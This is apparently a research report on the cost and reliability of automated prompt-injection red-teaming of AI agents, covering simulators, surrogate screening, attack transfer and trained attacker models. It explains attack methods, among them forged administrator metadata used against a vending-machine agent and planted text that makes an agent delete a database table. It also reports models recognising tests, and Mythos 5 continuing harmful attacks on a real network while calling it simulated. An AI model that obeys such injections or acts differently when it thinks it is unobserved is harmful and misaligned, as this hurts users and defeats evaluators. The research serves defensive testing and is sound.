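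None of these methods lowers the price of an attempt much, because the target's own model still has to run. In the earlier 50-step example, the environment accounted for only $0.10 of the $2.15. Having a model imitate the environment can even raise the price. The tool results in that example total 80,000 tokens, which would cost $1.20 to generate at the same illustrative prices. The imitating model would also have to read the growing history, which would add about $1.09 with caching. The attempt would then cost about $4.34, twice as much as before. A small model on the tester's own GPUs should be far cheaper, but may be less accurate.

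Whichever substitute for the live environment the tester picks, the agent should still run on its real software. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time when the model ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers had tuned the attacks on an agent such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, but a simplified imitation of the agent could easily change the success rate by as much.

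Low-fidelity simulations seem to miss real problems more often than they produce false ones. The *Taxonomy* paper finds that higher-fidelity benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behaviour than lower-fidelity ones that cover similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so fidelity may not fully explain the gap. Still, a low attack success rate in tests with a handful of mock tools is weak evidence that the deployed agent is safe.

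### The simulator behind ChatGPT Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described a simulator that the attacker can query in the middle of its own reasoning. For each proposed injection, the simulator runs what OpenAI calls a counterfactual rollout to show how the Atlas browser agent would behave if it came across that text, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. Each simulated encounter is still a rollout of the agent, so it still takes compute.

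OpenAI used the attacks to train a new version of the browser agent, which it released to all Atlas users, and used the traces to find weaknesses in its monitoring and safety instructions. It did not explain how the simulator produces web pages or report what share of the attacks that succeeded in simulation also worked in the live browser. The system is good evidence that a developer can search for attacks this way, but it gives someone planning a red-teaming budget no estimate of the simulator's error.

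### AdvSim2Real: an attack search inside a world model

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) supplies some of those missing numbers. The researchers trained a small web agent entirely inside WebWorld-14B, a world model that predicts the next page from the history of pages and actions. They kept the world model frozen throughout and used a frozen language model as the judge. They aimed to make the agent more robust, but half of their method is an automated attack search.

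The training has two stages. In the first, one model writes web tasks and the agent tries to complete them. The task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, since the agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. In the second stage, an adversary attacks the agent as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times without any attack, and the software saves each run.
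2. The adversary writes one injection and chooses the step at which it should appear. It gets only one injection per trajectory.
3. The software restores each saved run to that step by prefix replay and asks the world model to include the injected notice in the next page.
4. The agent continues from there, and the judge decides whether it completed the user's task.

The adversary earns a reward only for turning a clean success into a failure. For a given injection, the reward is

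$$R = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,b_i\,v_i}{\sum_i c_i} - \lambda\,\frac{n-1}{m}$$

where *cᵢ* is 1 if clean run *i* succeeded, *bᵢ* is 1 if the attacked version failed, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the injection passed a check that it had appeared on the page. The last term is a penalty for repetition: *n* counts the proposals for the task that closely resemble this one, including itself, *m* is the number of valid proposals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five of six clean runs succeed. With the injection, four of those five fail, but the text appeared in only three of the four. The reward before the penalty is 3/5.

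This design keeps the agent's own mistakes from being credited to the adversary, which matters because the base agent, before any training, failed about a quarter of its tasks without any attack. Anyone testing attacks meant to disrupt a task needs a similar comparison with attack-free runs.

Even so, some differences in outcome between clean and attacked runs happen by chance. Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs on the same task. In 29.1% of pairs the clean run succeeded and the attacked one failed, but in 5.5% the reverse happened, which shows how much the outcome varies between runs. In 13.4% of the pairs that went from success to failure, the agent took identical actions in both runs and only its final message differed. In one example, the injected notice led the world model to show a "Submission blocked" page after the agent submitted a form, although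 a real site would have accepted the form regardless of the notice. The agent then told the user that the submission had been blocked.

The final agent completed 57.48% of tasks under attack from the trained adversaries, up from 48.07% for the base agent. Under attack from Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in the training, the final agent completed 30.72% of tasks, up from 23.00% for the base agent. Most of that gain came in the first round of adversarial training.

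However, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the injections Kimi-K3 requested never appeared. It asked for one in 95.0% to 98.0% of episodes, and the world model displayed one in 72.3% to 80.9%. The world model, WebWorld-14B, learned from real websites and tends to soften or drop requests that would make a page look implausible. This keeps out attacks that no page author could carry out, but it can also suppress realistic ones. The problem was worse with the trained adversaries, whose exact requested text was visible in fewer than 0.5% of episodes. The pages still changed in other ways, and the agent did worse after a request, but it was unclear exactly what text the agent had resisted.

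The published costs are incomplete. One recorded iteration took two GPUs for 20 hours and 46 minutes, or 41.54 GPU-hours, which would cost about $83 at $2 per GPU-hour. That iteration belonged to the first stage and included no attacks, so it is only a rough guide to the price of an attack search. In the Kimi-K3 test, fees for the attacker and the judge came to less than $40 for about 1,200 episodes, or around three cents each. That figure excludes the agent and the world model, which ran on the researchers' own machines.

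### How far the simulation was from a real browser

Hashmi and colleagues also ran the base agent and its three first-stage successors without attacks on the same 150 form-filling tasks in a real Chromium browser. A program checked each submitted form against the correct values and counted a run as a strict success only if every value matched. The last two columns of the table compare individual runs in the two environments.

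| Agent | Completed in simulation | Strict success in browser | Succeeded only in simulation | Succeeded only in browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.89% | 25.56% | 51.8% | 2.4% |
| After round 1 | 78.00% | 31.78% | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| After round 2 | 77.11% | 43.56% | 35.6% | 2.0% |
| After round 3 | 79.33% | 44.44% | 36.4% | 1.6% |

The base agent scored almost three times as high in simulation as in the browser. The two columns use different scoring, but this explains only a little of the gap. When the language-model judge also scored the browser runs, it passed 31%, so its leniency there accounts for only about five or six points. Most of the gap arose during the runs, because the world model accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected and sometimes displayed values the agent had never entered. The judge then counted those false pages as evidence of success.

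The simulation correctly showed that training improved the agent, but it was poor at finer comparisons. The agent scored slightly lower after round 2 than after round 1 in simulation but almost 12 points higher in the browser, so a team using the simulation to choose between those two versions would have picked the worse one.

These figures come from clean tasks, so they don't give the error rate for attacks. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the robustness gains in the browser, and nobody knows how many of the simulated attacks would have worked there. An environment that is too forgiving could easily distort an attack test. If the agent completes a form in simulation that it would fail to complete on the real site, it may reach planted text that it would never have seen there.

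### False findings and missed findings

A false finding is an attack that succeeds in the simulation but not on the real system. The simulated bank may lack the confirmation screen that would have stopped the payment, or the world model may predict a consequence that would not occur, as with the blocked submission. False findings waste the developer's time, but they are fairly easy to catch because a careful tester reruns every success on the real system anyway.

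A missed finding is an attack that fails in the simulation but would have worked in reality. This can happen when the world model leaves out the planted text, or when the mock inbox can't display the forged email thread that would have made the request convincing. Missed findings are more dangerous because nothing prompts the tester to look at them again. Some are easy to prevent. If the attack is plain text, the software can insert it directly into the predicted page, or at least check that it is there before running the rest of the rollout.

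Simulations also tend to have fewer complications than real deployments. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, reports that its simulated environments can't fully reproduce conditions such as ambiguity, unreliable tools, and conflicts between finishing a task and staying safe. For example, an agent might be more likely to follow a planted "alternative payment method" after a payment tool times out. If the simulated tool never times out, the search won't find that weakness.

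### Agents that recognise a test

The target can also cause errors if it notices that its surroundings are artificial. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling a simulated robot on hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, the models appeared to suspect a test in 6% of episodes when they acted step by step and saw the results, and in 19% when they responded only once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared suspicious and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they appeared suspicious.

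The comparison can't show whether suspecting a simulation made the models more careful, because an obviously dangerous task might cause both the suspicion and the caution. If suspicion did make them more careful, a simulated test would underestimate the danger in deployment. Suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then poured the liquid anyway.

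*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,680 agent runs. Clear signs that a model suspected a test usually accompanied a refusal or a safe result, with one exception. The study searched for words that might indicate suspicion, but most matches were false positives, such as a reference to a service that really was simulated as part of the task. A tester using this method has to read the matches, and will still miss any suspicion that the model doesn't express.

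Recognizing a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped if they had believed the targets were real, in which case the 30% figure overstates how often they would cause severe harm in a live environment.

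However, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence of how it would act outside one. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated while it was connected to the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. So a tester shouldn't dismiss a successful injection just because the agent said its environment was simulated.

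A better response is to make the simulation harder to recognise and then test whether the target's model can still recognise it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup whose trajectories the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Another team could copy this check by mixing simulated and real trajectories and asking the target's model to sort them. If the model sorts most of them correctly, the tester can ask what gave the simulation away, which is often something simple like an inbox with only five messages.

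### Confirming results on a faithful system

To measure both kinds of error, the tester needs a system close enough to the real one to settle disagreements. Usually this is a staging copy, a private version of the product that runs the real code with test accounts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes moving in steps from the simulator to staging copies with real interfaces, and then to a few monitored real workflows in which a person approves any action with serious consequences. The comparison itself could go like this:

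1. Load the same messages, files and account balances into the staging copy, and use the same version of the agent.
2. Rerun every simulated success there, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Draw a random sample of the simulated failures and run those in the staging copy as well.
4. Rerun the same successes and failures in the simulator, to see how often the result changes by chance.
5. Read the trajectories wherever the two environments disagree, and fix the simulator if the cause is likely to recur.

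Suppose a search makes 600 simulated attempts and 30 succeed. When the tester repeats those 30 in the staging copy, 18 succeed. If only 20 of the 30 succeed when rerun in the simulator, chance explains most of the drop from 30 to 18. Without the simulator rerun, the tester would count all 12 failures as false findings and blame the simulator for the agent's own variability.

The tester also reruns 57 of the 570 failures in the staging copy, and one succeeds. Scaling up suggests about ten missed successes among the 570, so the simulated search found 18 out of roughly 28. This estimate is very rough, because with one success in 57, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from one to more than 50. Even if all 57 had failed again, there could still have been up to about 29 missed successes at 95% confidence.

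The staging runs total 87, about 15% of the original search, and the simulator reruns add another 87. A tester who can't do that many runs should cut the reruns of successes before the sample of failures, since a handful of confirmed attacks is enough to show that a weakness exists. It also helps to sample more heavily from suspicious failures, such as those where the planted text never appeared or the agent mentioned a test. The tester then has to estimate the rate for each group separately, because the sample no longer represents all the failures.

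If the agent can recognise the staging copy as a test, the simulation and the staging copy may share the same error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. This is the main reason to finish with a few attempts on the production system, with the owner's permission and only for actions the team can undo.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

OpenAI followed this route from simulation to production when it tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office. Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs, runs the machine. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

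GPT-Red tried many messages on a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one, and it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the production system and achieved all three goals. The attack used made-up metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and by July 2026 new safeguards were being tested.

Searching on the real machine would have put dozens of strange messages in the office Slack, and each successful attempt would have set a wrong price or cancelled somebody's order. With the simulation, only the final attack had those effects. It probably helped that the weakness lay in how the agent judged a claim of authority, which depends mainly on the agent's model and instructions and hardly at all on the details of the stock system. A close simulation can reproduce the model and instructions.

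The test clearly demonstrates that an attack developed in simulation can work in production, but it covers only one agent and three goals. OpenAI did not report the number of simulated attempts or whether any attack that worked on the simulated Vendy failed on the real one. It also had no reason to replay messages that failed in simulation on the real machine, so the test gives no estimate of how many working attacks the simulation missed.

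## Searching against a cheaper target first

Even in a simulated environment, the tester pays for the target's own model on every attempt, and on long tasks that is usually the largest cost. To reduce this cost, the tester can first try each candidate on a surrogate target, a cheaper model or system that stands in for the real one, and run only the promising candidates on the real target.

A surrogate can be a smaller model running the same agent software and tools, which lowers the cost of every step. It can also be an earlier version of the target, but that may cost as much per rollout as the current one, so it saves money mainly when rollouts from an earlier test can be reused. A tester can also keep the agent's model and replace a costly component around it, such as a second model that checks each action, but this reduces only that component's cost. The cheapest surrogate to run is a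 learned predictor, which scores a candidate without running an agent, though the past rollouts used to train it also cost money.

### When screening pays

Suppose a share *p* of *N* candidates would succeed on the target. Testing them all at a cost of *c_t* each finds *Np* successes, so each success costs *c_t*/*p*. With screening, the tester runs all *N* on the surrogate at *c_s* each, and the surrogate flags a share *f* of them for a run on the target. If the flagged candidates include a share *r* of the true successes, the cost per success becomes

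$$\frac{c_s + f\,c_t}{p\,r}$$

which is lower than *c_t*/*p* when

$$\frac{c_s}{c_t} + f < r$$

The left side is the cost of the screened search as a fraction of the cost of testing everything. The right side is the fraction of successes that the screened search keeps.

In a hypothetical search, 10 of 1,000 candidates would succeed on the target. A rollout costs $5 on the target and $0.25 on the surrogate, which wrongly flags 5% of the 990 candidates that would fail.

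| | No screening | Surrogate catches 60% | Surrogate catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate rollouts | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Candidates run on the target | 1,000 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Target rollouts | $5,000 | $277.50 | $252.50 |
| Successes found | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Cost per success | $500 | $88 | $503 |

At *r* = 60%, the cost per success falls by more than 80%, but the tester loses four of the ten successes. At *r* = 10%, the saving disappears.

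If new candidates are easy to write, the tester can make up for the lost successes by screening more candidates. With the original $5,000, the tester could screen about 9,500 candidates and find about 57 successes. But screening more candidates won't reveal a weakness that the target has and the surrogate lacks.

Recovering the lost successes with the same surrogate is expensive. Suppose the tester runs each candidate three times on the surrogate and flags it if any run succeeds. If this raises *r* to 80% and false alarms to about 14%, the search costs about $1,500 and finds eight successes. The two extra successes cost roughly $480 each, almost as much as a success costs without screening.

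A surrogate that flags candidates at random catches the same share of successes as of all candidates, so *r* equals *f* and screening never saves anything. A very weak surrogate has nearly the same problem because it flags almost every candidate. For a learned predictor, *c_s* is close to zero, but its training cost *K* adds *K*/(*N c_t*) to the left side of the condition.

### How many successes a weaker model catches

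The most direct evidence on *r* comes from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which ran the same 630 injections on six models acting as browser agents in copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 was the most resistant model, with 80 successful attacks against it. The table treats GPT-5 as the target and the other five models as surrogates. The fourth column gives the highest price, as a share of GPT-5's, at which screening on a surrogate would save money.

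| Surrogate | Flagged (*f*) | GPT-5 successes caught (*r*) | Break-even price (*r* − *f*) | Flagged attacks that worked on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 74% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 79% | 49% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 89% | 46% | 26% |

Any of these models would have been a useful surrogate at half the price of GPT-5 or a little less. DeepSeek-R1 caught nearly as many successes as Claude Sonnet 3.7 but flagged twice as many candidates, so the tester would need twice as many follow-up runs.

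These values of *r* are probably too optimistic for a long task. A click is only the first step of most attacks, and a small model that clicks may behave differently from a large one ten steps later. The overlap may also come more from the pages than from the wording of the attacks. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5, and the benchmark generally used either a button or a link for a given task, so a surrogate could do well by identifying the tasks where attacks are easy. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem with predictors of ordinary task failure, which can score well by ranking tasks by difficulty even if they can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. A surrogate that only identifies easy tasks helps a tester decide where to plant an attack, but it doesn't help them choose between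 two versions of the text.

A public competition provides evidence on a more resistant target. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, which would be the range of *r* if Opus were the target. Some of the misses are due to chance, since attacks often failed even when rerun on the model they had originally broken. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for use on another model, which may have inflated the overlap.

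Almost no attacks transferred in the other direction. Of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results are compatible because a weak model can be vulnerable to most attacks that work on a strong one and to many others. Using a weaker model to screen attacks written for Opus could therefore keep about half or more of the successful ones, but attacks developed entirely on Qwen would probably fail on Opus.

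A tester can estimate *r* cheaply by running attacks that have already worked on the target against the surrogate. With 20 such attacks and the prices above, this costs $5. If the surrogate flags 12, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Sampling the unflagged candidates is much less efficient. In the example, only 4 of about 945 would succeed, so a $500 sample of 100 would most likely contain none. But the estimate is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, which may not resemble the known ones.

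### Letting the attacker learn from the surrogate

Screening is meant for candidates generated without using the surrogate. If the attacker learns from the surrogate's responses, its candidates increasingly target that model's particular weaknesses, and an *r* measured on a fixed set of attacks no longer applies.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Climbing the Hill* how much the choice of surrogate matters. They trained a small attacker model by reinforcement learning, first against easier targets and then harder ones. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 cases in shopping, GitHub and everyday-assistant tasks. The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra.

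| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training directly on either final target failed because no attempt succeeded. GPT-4o-mini was too easy a first target. The attacker learned to break it, but Luna blocked nearly all of the resulting attacks, so the second stage also began with almost no successes. GPT-5-nano was hard enough that attacks learned against it sometimes worked on Luna.

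Yin and colleagues suggest running the attacker on the next target before each training stage, without updating it, and continuing only if some attacks succeed. One attempt on each of the 180 GitHub cases they trained on would take 180 rollouts, far less than completing a training stage and only then finding that it failed. Zero successes wouldn't be conclusive, because an attacker with a 1% success rate would fail all 180 attempts about one time in six.

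An attacker that adapts well to its target can also make transfer worse. Wallace and colleagues found that the attacks an early version of GPT-Red developed against one target did not always work on eight others. Tailoring attacks to one target is useful when the attacker works on the real target, but attacks tailored to a surrogate may not work on anything else. Wallace and colleagues don't give an overall transfer rate to use as *r*.

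Some attacks found on a small model also work on others. Chen and colleagues optimised injections on GPT-5-nano and tried them on five other models. One recurring pattern of tokens succeeded on up to 70 pairs of user task and attacker goal on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester would probably count these successes as one finding, but they show that a search on a cheap model can expose a broad weakness in another.

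### Earlier versions and cheaper components

Attacks generally work better on a target's earlier versions. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. An old version is therefore a good source of successful attacks, but the replay doesn't show whether these include the ones that work on the new version.

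In the competition data, the same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If a tester already has the results for the old version, *c_s* is zero, and screening saves money as long as more than 45% of the attacks that work on the new version also work on the old one. Even if all of them did, only about 36% of the attacks that work on the old version would work on the new one. If the tester has to run the old version at the same price as the new one, *c_s*/*c_t* is 1 and screening can't save money.

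A trained attacker may stay more effective when the target changes. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, then tested it on version 1.3, which Meta says is more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker's ASR at 10 fell from 82.3% to 73.9%. Without the extra training, it reached 22.0% on version 1.3, so most of what the further-trained attacker had learned from the old version still applied. This won't always happen, because a developer can train the new version on the old attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

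Replacing only one component keeps the surrogate closer to the real target. Ma and colleagues did this for Progent and DRIFT, two of the defences they tested with AutoDojo. Both defences use a second language model to limit what the agent may do. To control costs, Ma and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B in this role during the search. They then measured the final attacks with GPT-4o, which the defences' designers had used.

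The attacker therefore adapted to a slightly different defence from the one used in the final evaluation, so Ma and colleagues treat the reported ASR as a lower bound on what an attacker could reach by searching against the GPT-4o version.

AutoDojo doesn't report how much money this saved. For example, if the second model accounts for half the cost of a rollout and its replacement costs a tenth as much, the rollout costs 45% less. With *f* at about 5%, using the cheaper system only for screening would save money if it caught more than about 60% of the successes. That seems achievable when the agent's own model and tools stay the same, but moving the search entirely to the cheaper system, as AutoDojo did, saves the full 45% without any screening runs.

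### Predicting failures from weaker versions

The idea of learning from weaker versions of an agent is older than language-model agents. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) looked for rare failures in two kinds of trained agent, one driving a simulated car and the other keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, even the 300,000 episodes used to train it would have contained only about three falls.

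Agents fail much more often early in training. Uesato and colleagues used those episodes, which had already been run, to train a predictor that estimates the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many random starting situations, ran the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

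| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Speed-up including the predictor's training | 27 times | 61 times |

The figures are medians over five agents. The gap between the third row and the last shows why a planner should include the time it takes to train the predictor, which was 70 minutes for the humanoid.

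A simpler method was to rerun the starting situations that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this typically took 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 33 using the predictor, and for one agent it found none. That agent had learned to handle those situations but still failed in others. Replaying attacks that worked last year on a new model has the same limitation.

The predictor works only if the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one. It can misjudge the size of the risk as long as it ranks the situations correctly. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing and gives some protection if the predictor is wrong.

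Later work applies parts of this idea to language models. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples five responses to each prompt and uses the results to train a predictor that chooses which prompts to test further. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) trains a language model to predict whether an agent will fail an ordinary task, and reports good accuracy on new tasks across several agent models. Nobody appears to have trained a predictor on attacks against weak agents and used it to choose attacks on a stronger one, so there is no comparable measurement of *r* for red-teaming.

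Another method creates the weaker versions artificially. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a base model and a version fine-tuned to fail less often. They combine the two models' probabilities for each next token:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{tuned}}) - \log Z$$

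where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values reverse the fine-tuning further, so failures become common enough to count. The method measures the failure rate *P*\* at one such value, α\*, and uses the token probabilities of the failures to estimate *s*, the slope of the log failure rate. It then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model:

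$$P(-1) \approx P^*\,e^{-(\alpha^*+1)\,s}$$

In one example, the failure was comparing two secret codes insecurely, and 124 of 1,024 completions failed at α\* = 4.5. A slope of 1.5 would give an estimated rate of about 3 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Each estimate took at most about 1,000 labelled completions, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands.

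The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, which an outsider attacking a commercial agent won't have. The tests also used short pieces of code, where extrapolation errors have less room to build up than in a 50-step rollout. And because it estimates how often a known failure occurs, it can't replace a search for new attacks.

### A cheaper attacker is a different saving

A tester can also cut costs by using a smaller model to write the attacks. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to imitate the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They had DeepSeek-R1 organise its reasoning under four headings: what the test case is, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use and how to apply them. They trained the small model first on short summaries of this reasoning from successful attacks, then with reinforcement learning.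 The table gives the share of initially refused test cases in which each attacker succeeded within three attempts.

| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with structured reasoning | 50.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% |

The trained model matched its teacher almost exactly, and on GPT-5 it wrote about 3,400 tokens per test case instead of 9,100. But each attempt still takes a full target rollout. At the earlier illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, the teacher's input and output tokens would cost about 16 cents per test case, while three target rollouts at $5 each would cost $15, so even a free attacker would save only about 1%.

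Zhou and colleagues trained SIRAJ's attacker against a cheaper target, GPT-5-mini, which they used both to collect the teacher's attacks and to run the reinforcement learning. Their settings imply up to about 57,000 attempts. At the screening example's prices of $0.25 and $5 per attempt, these would cost about $14,000 and $285,000. The attacker also worked on GPT-5 and o4-mini without training on either. It transferred less well to agents whose tools were all new to it, where it did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B but worse than DeepSeek-R1.

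## Which attacks a limited budget leaves untested

Cheaper rollouts still don't let a tester try every kind of attack. Suppose an agent has 20 insertion points, such as email bodies, calendar entries and web pages. The tester cares about 10 attacker goals, and the attacker knows 15 strategies for wording an injection. Trying each combination once takes

$$20 \times 10 \times 15 = 3{,}000 \text{ rollouts}$$

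At $1.43 each, the lowest price for Claude 5 in the earlier table of ordinary agent tasks, this costs $4,290. But an attacker can also plant text in two places, such as an email and the invoice attached to it. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 insertion points, and each text can use any of the 15 strategies, which gives

$$190 \times 10 \times 15^2 = 427{,}500 \text{ rollouts}$$

at a cost of about $611,000. Three insertion points would take 38.5 million rollouts and $55 million. In general, using *m* of *n* insertion points with *g* goals and *s* strategies gives

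$$\binom{n}{m}\,g\,s^m$$

combinations. A budget of 600 rollouts covers a fifth of the single-injection tests and about 0.14% of the tests with two insertion points. Even that is generous, because each combination gets only one attempt with one wording.

Software testers often handle this problem by covering every pair of choices instead of every full combination. With 300 well-chosen tests, a red team can pair each insertion point with every goal and every strategy, and each goal with every strategy. These tests would cost $429 and leave half of the 600 rollouts for follow-up. If a weakness depends on only two of the three choices, at least one test will cover it, although a single attempt may still fail by chance. If it depends on a specific combination of all three, the chance that the tests cover it is only one in ten.

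Most automated searches don't spread their attempts this evenly. They save rollouts by narrowing the space of attacks they try, which also limits the weaknesses they can find.

### Choosing the insertion point in advance

Fixing one insertion point cuts the 3,000 tests to 150. Wallace and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPT-Red at OpenAI. They typically chose the position of each attack beforehand and let the attacker change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. This keeps attacks realistic and simplifies training, but the attacker never learns to look for a better place for its text.

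A poor choice of insertion point can make a vulnerable agent look safe. Syros and colleagues use a system that chooses the point by running the web agent on the user's task, recording which parts of each page the agent encounters, and ranking them by visibility, the access an attacker would need, and the amount of text that would fit. If the planted text never reaches the model, the system tries the next point on the list. In a simulated forum, replies to existing posts worked best. New posts mostly failed because other posts soon buried them and the agent never saw them. A tester who used only new posts would have recorded a series of failures without learning whether the agent could resist the attack.

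Syros and colleagues also compared their attacks with the fixed template from WASP, an earlier benchmark with hand-picked insertion points. Over ten runs on each of three applications, their attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and the template 20%. The comparison favours their system because they chose goals it had already achieved. The attacks also differed from the template in wording as well as location. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify using some rollouts to find out what the agent reads.

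Limiting the attack goals to one application can also hide weaknesses. In one test, text planted in a reply to a classified advertisement led the agent to open a separate database tool and delete a table of orders. A tester who examined the two applications separately would have missed this weakness.

Ranking insertion points can also leave the lower-ranked ones untested, because the system moves to the next goal once an attack succeeds. If an attack through forum replies succeeds, a developer who then protects them won't know whether post titles were also vulnerable.

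### Leaving out long, hard or open-ended tasks

Testers can also save budget by dropping tasks that produce little information. Ma and colleagues did this by leaving AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, out of AutoDojo. The agent had completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of these cases, so a search would have used much of its budget on attacks that could not succeed.

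This was a sensible way to save rollouts, but it removed 560 of the benchmark's 949 task pairs, including roughly 264 in which the agent had completed at least one of the two tasks. The omitted tasks are also the ones most like the work of the bill-paying email assistant. AutoDojo's results on banking, Slack and travel tasks are therefore weak evidence of how such an assistant handles a long inbox. The gap matters more as agents improve, because an agent that can finish a long task can also carry out an attack in the middle of it.

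A tester could exclude fewer pairs by dropping only the tasks and goals that the agent can't complete. The 560 pairs combine 40 user tasks with 14 attacker goals, so running each user task once without an attack and each goal once as an ordinary request takes 54 rollouts. Hofer and colleagues kept some workspace tasks among their 80 pairs, so a small study can include them.

Cutting tasks at random can also remove the most vulnerable ones. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves open. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user gave the action and all its details, 31.1% where the agent had to read some details from a document, and 54.2% where the user left the action itself to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

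Only 4 of the 57 user tasks were of this last kind, and they produced 24 cases, so the 54.2% is a rough figure. A tester who kept 20 of the 57 tasks at random would miss all four about one time in six, so it is safer to sample from each kind separately.

### Favouring quick successes

A short search mostly finds attacks that are easy to find. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers produced simple attempts to override the system's instructions early in training, and stronger, more complex attacks only later. The later attacks included the one that imitates the target's own reasoning, which was among the most effective against GPT-5.1. A search that stopped early could have missed it.

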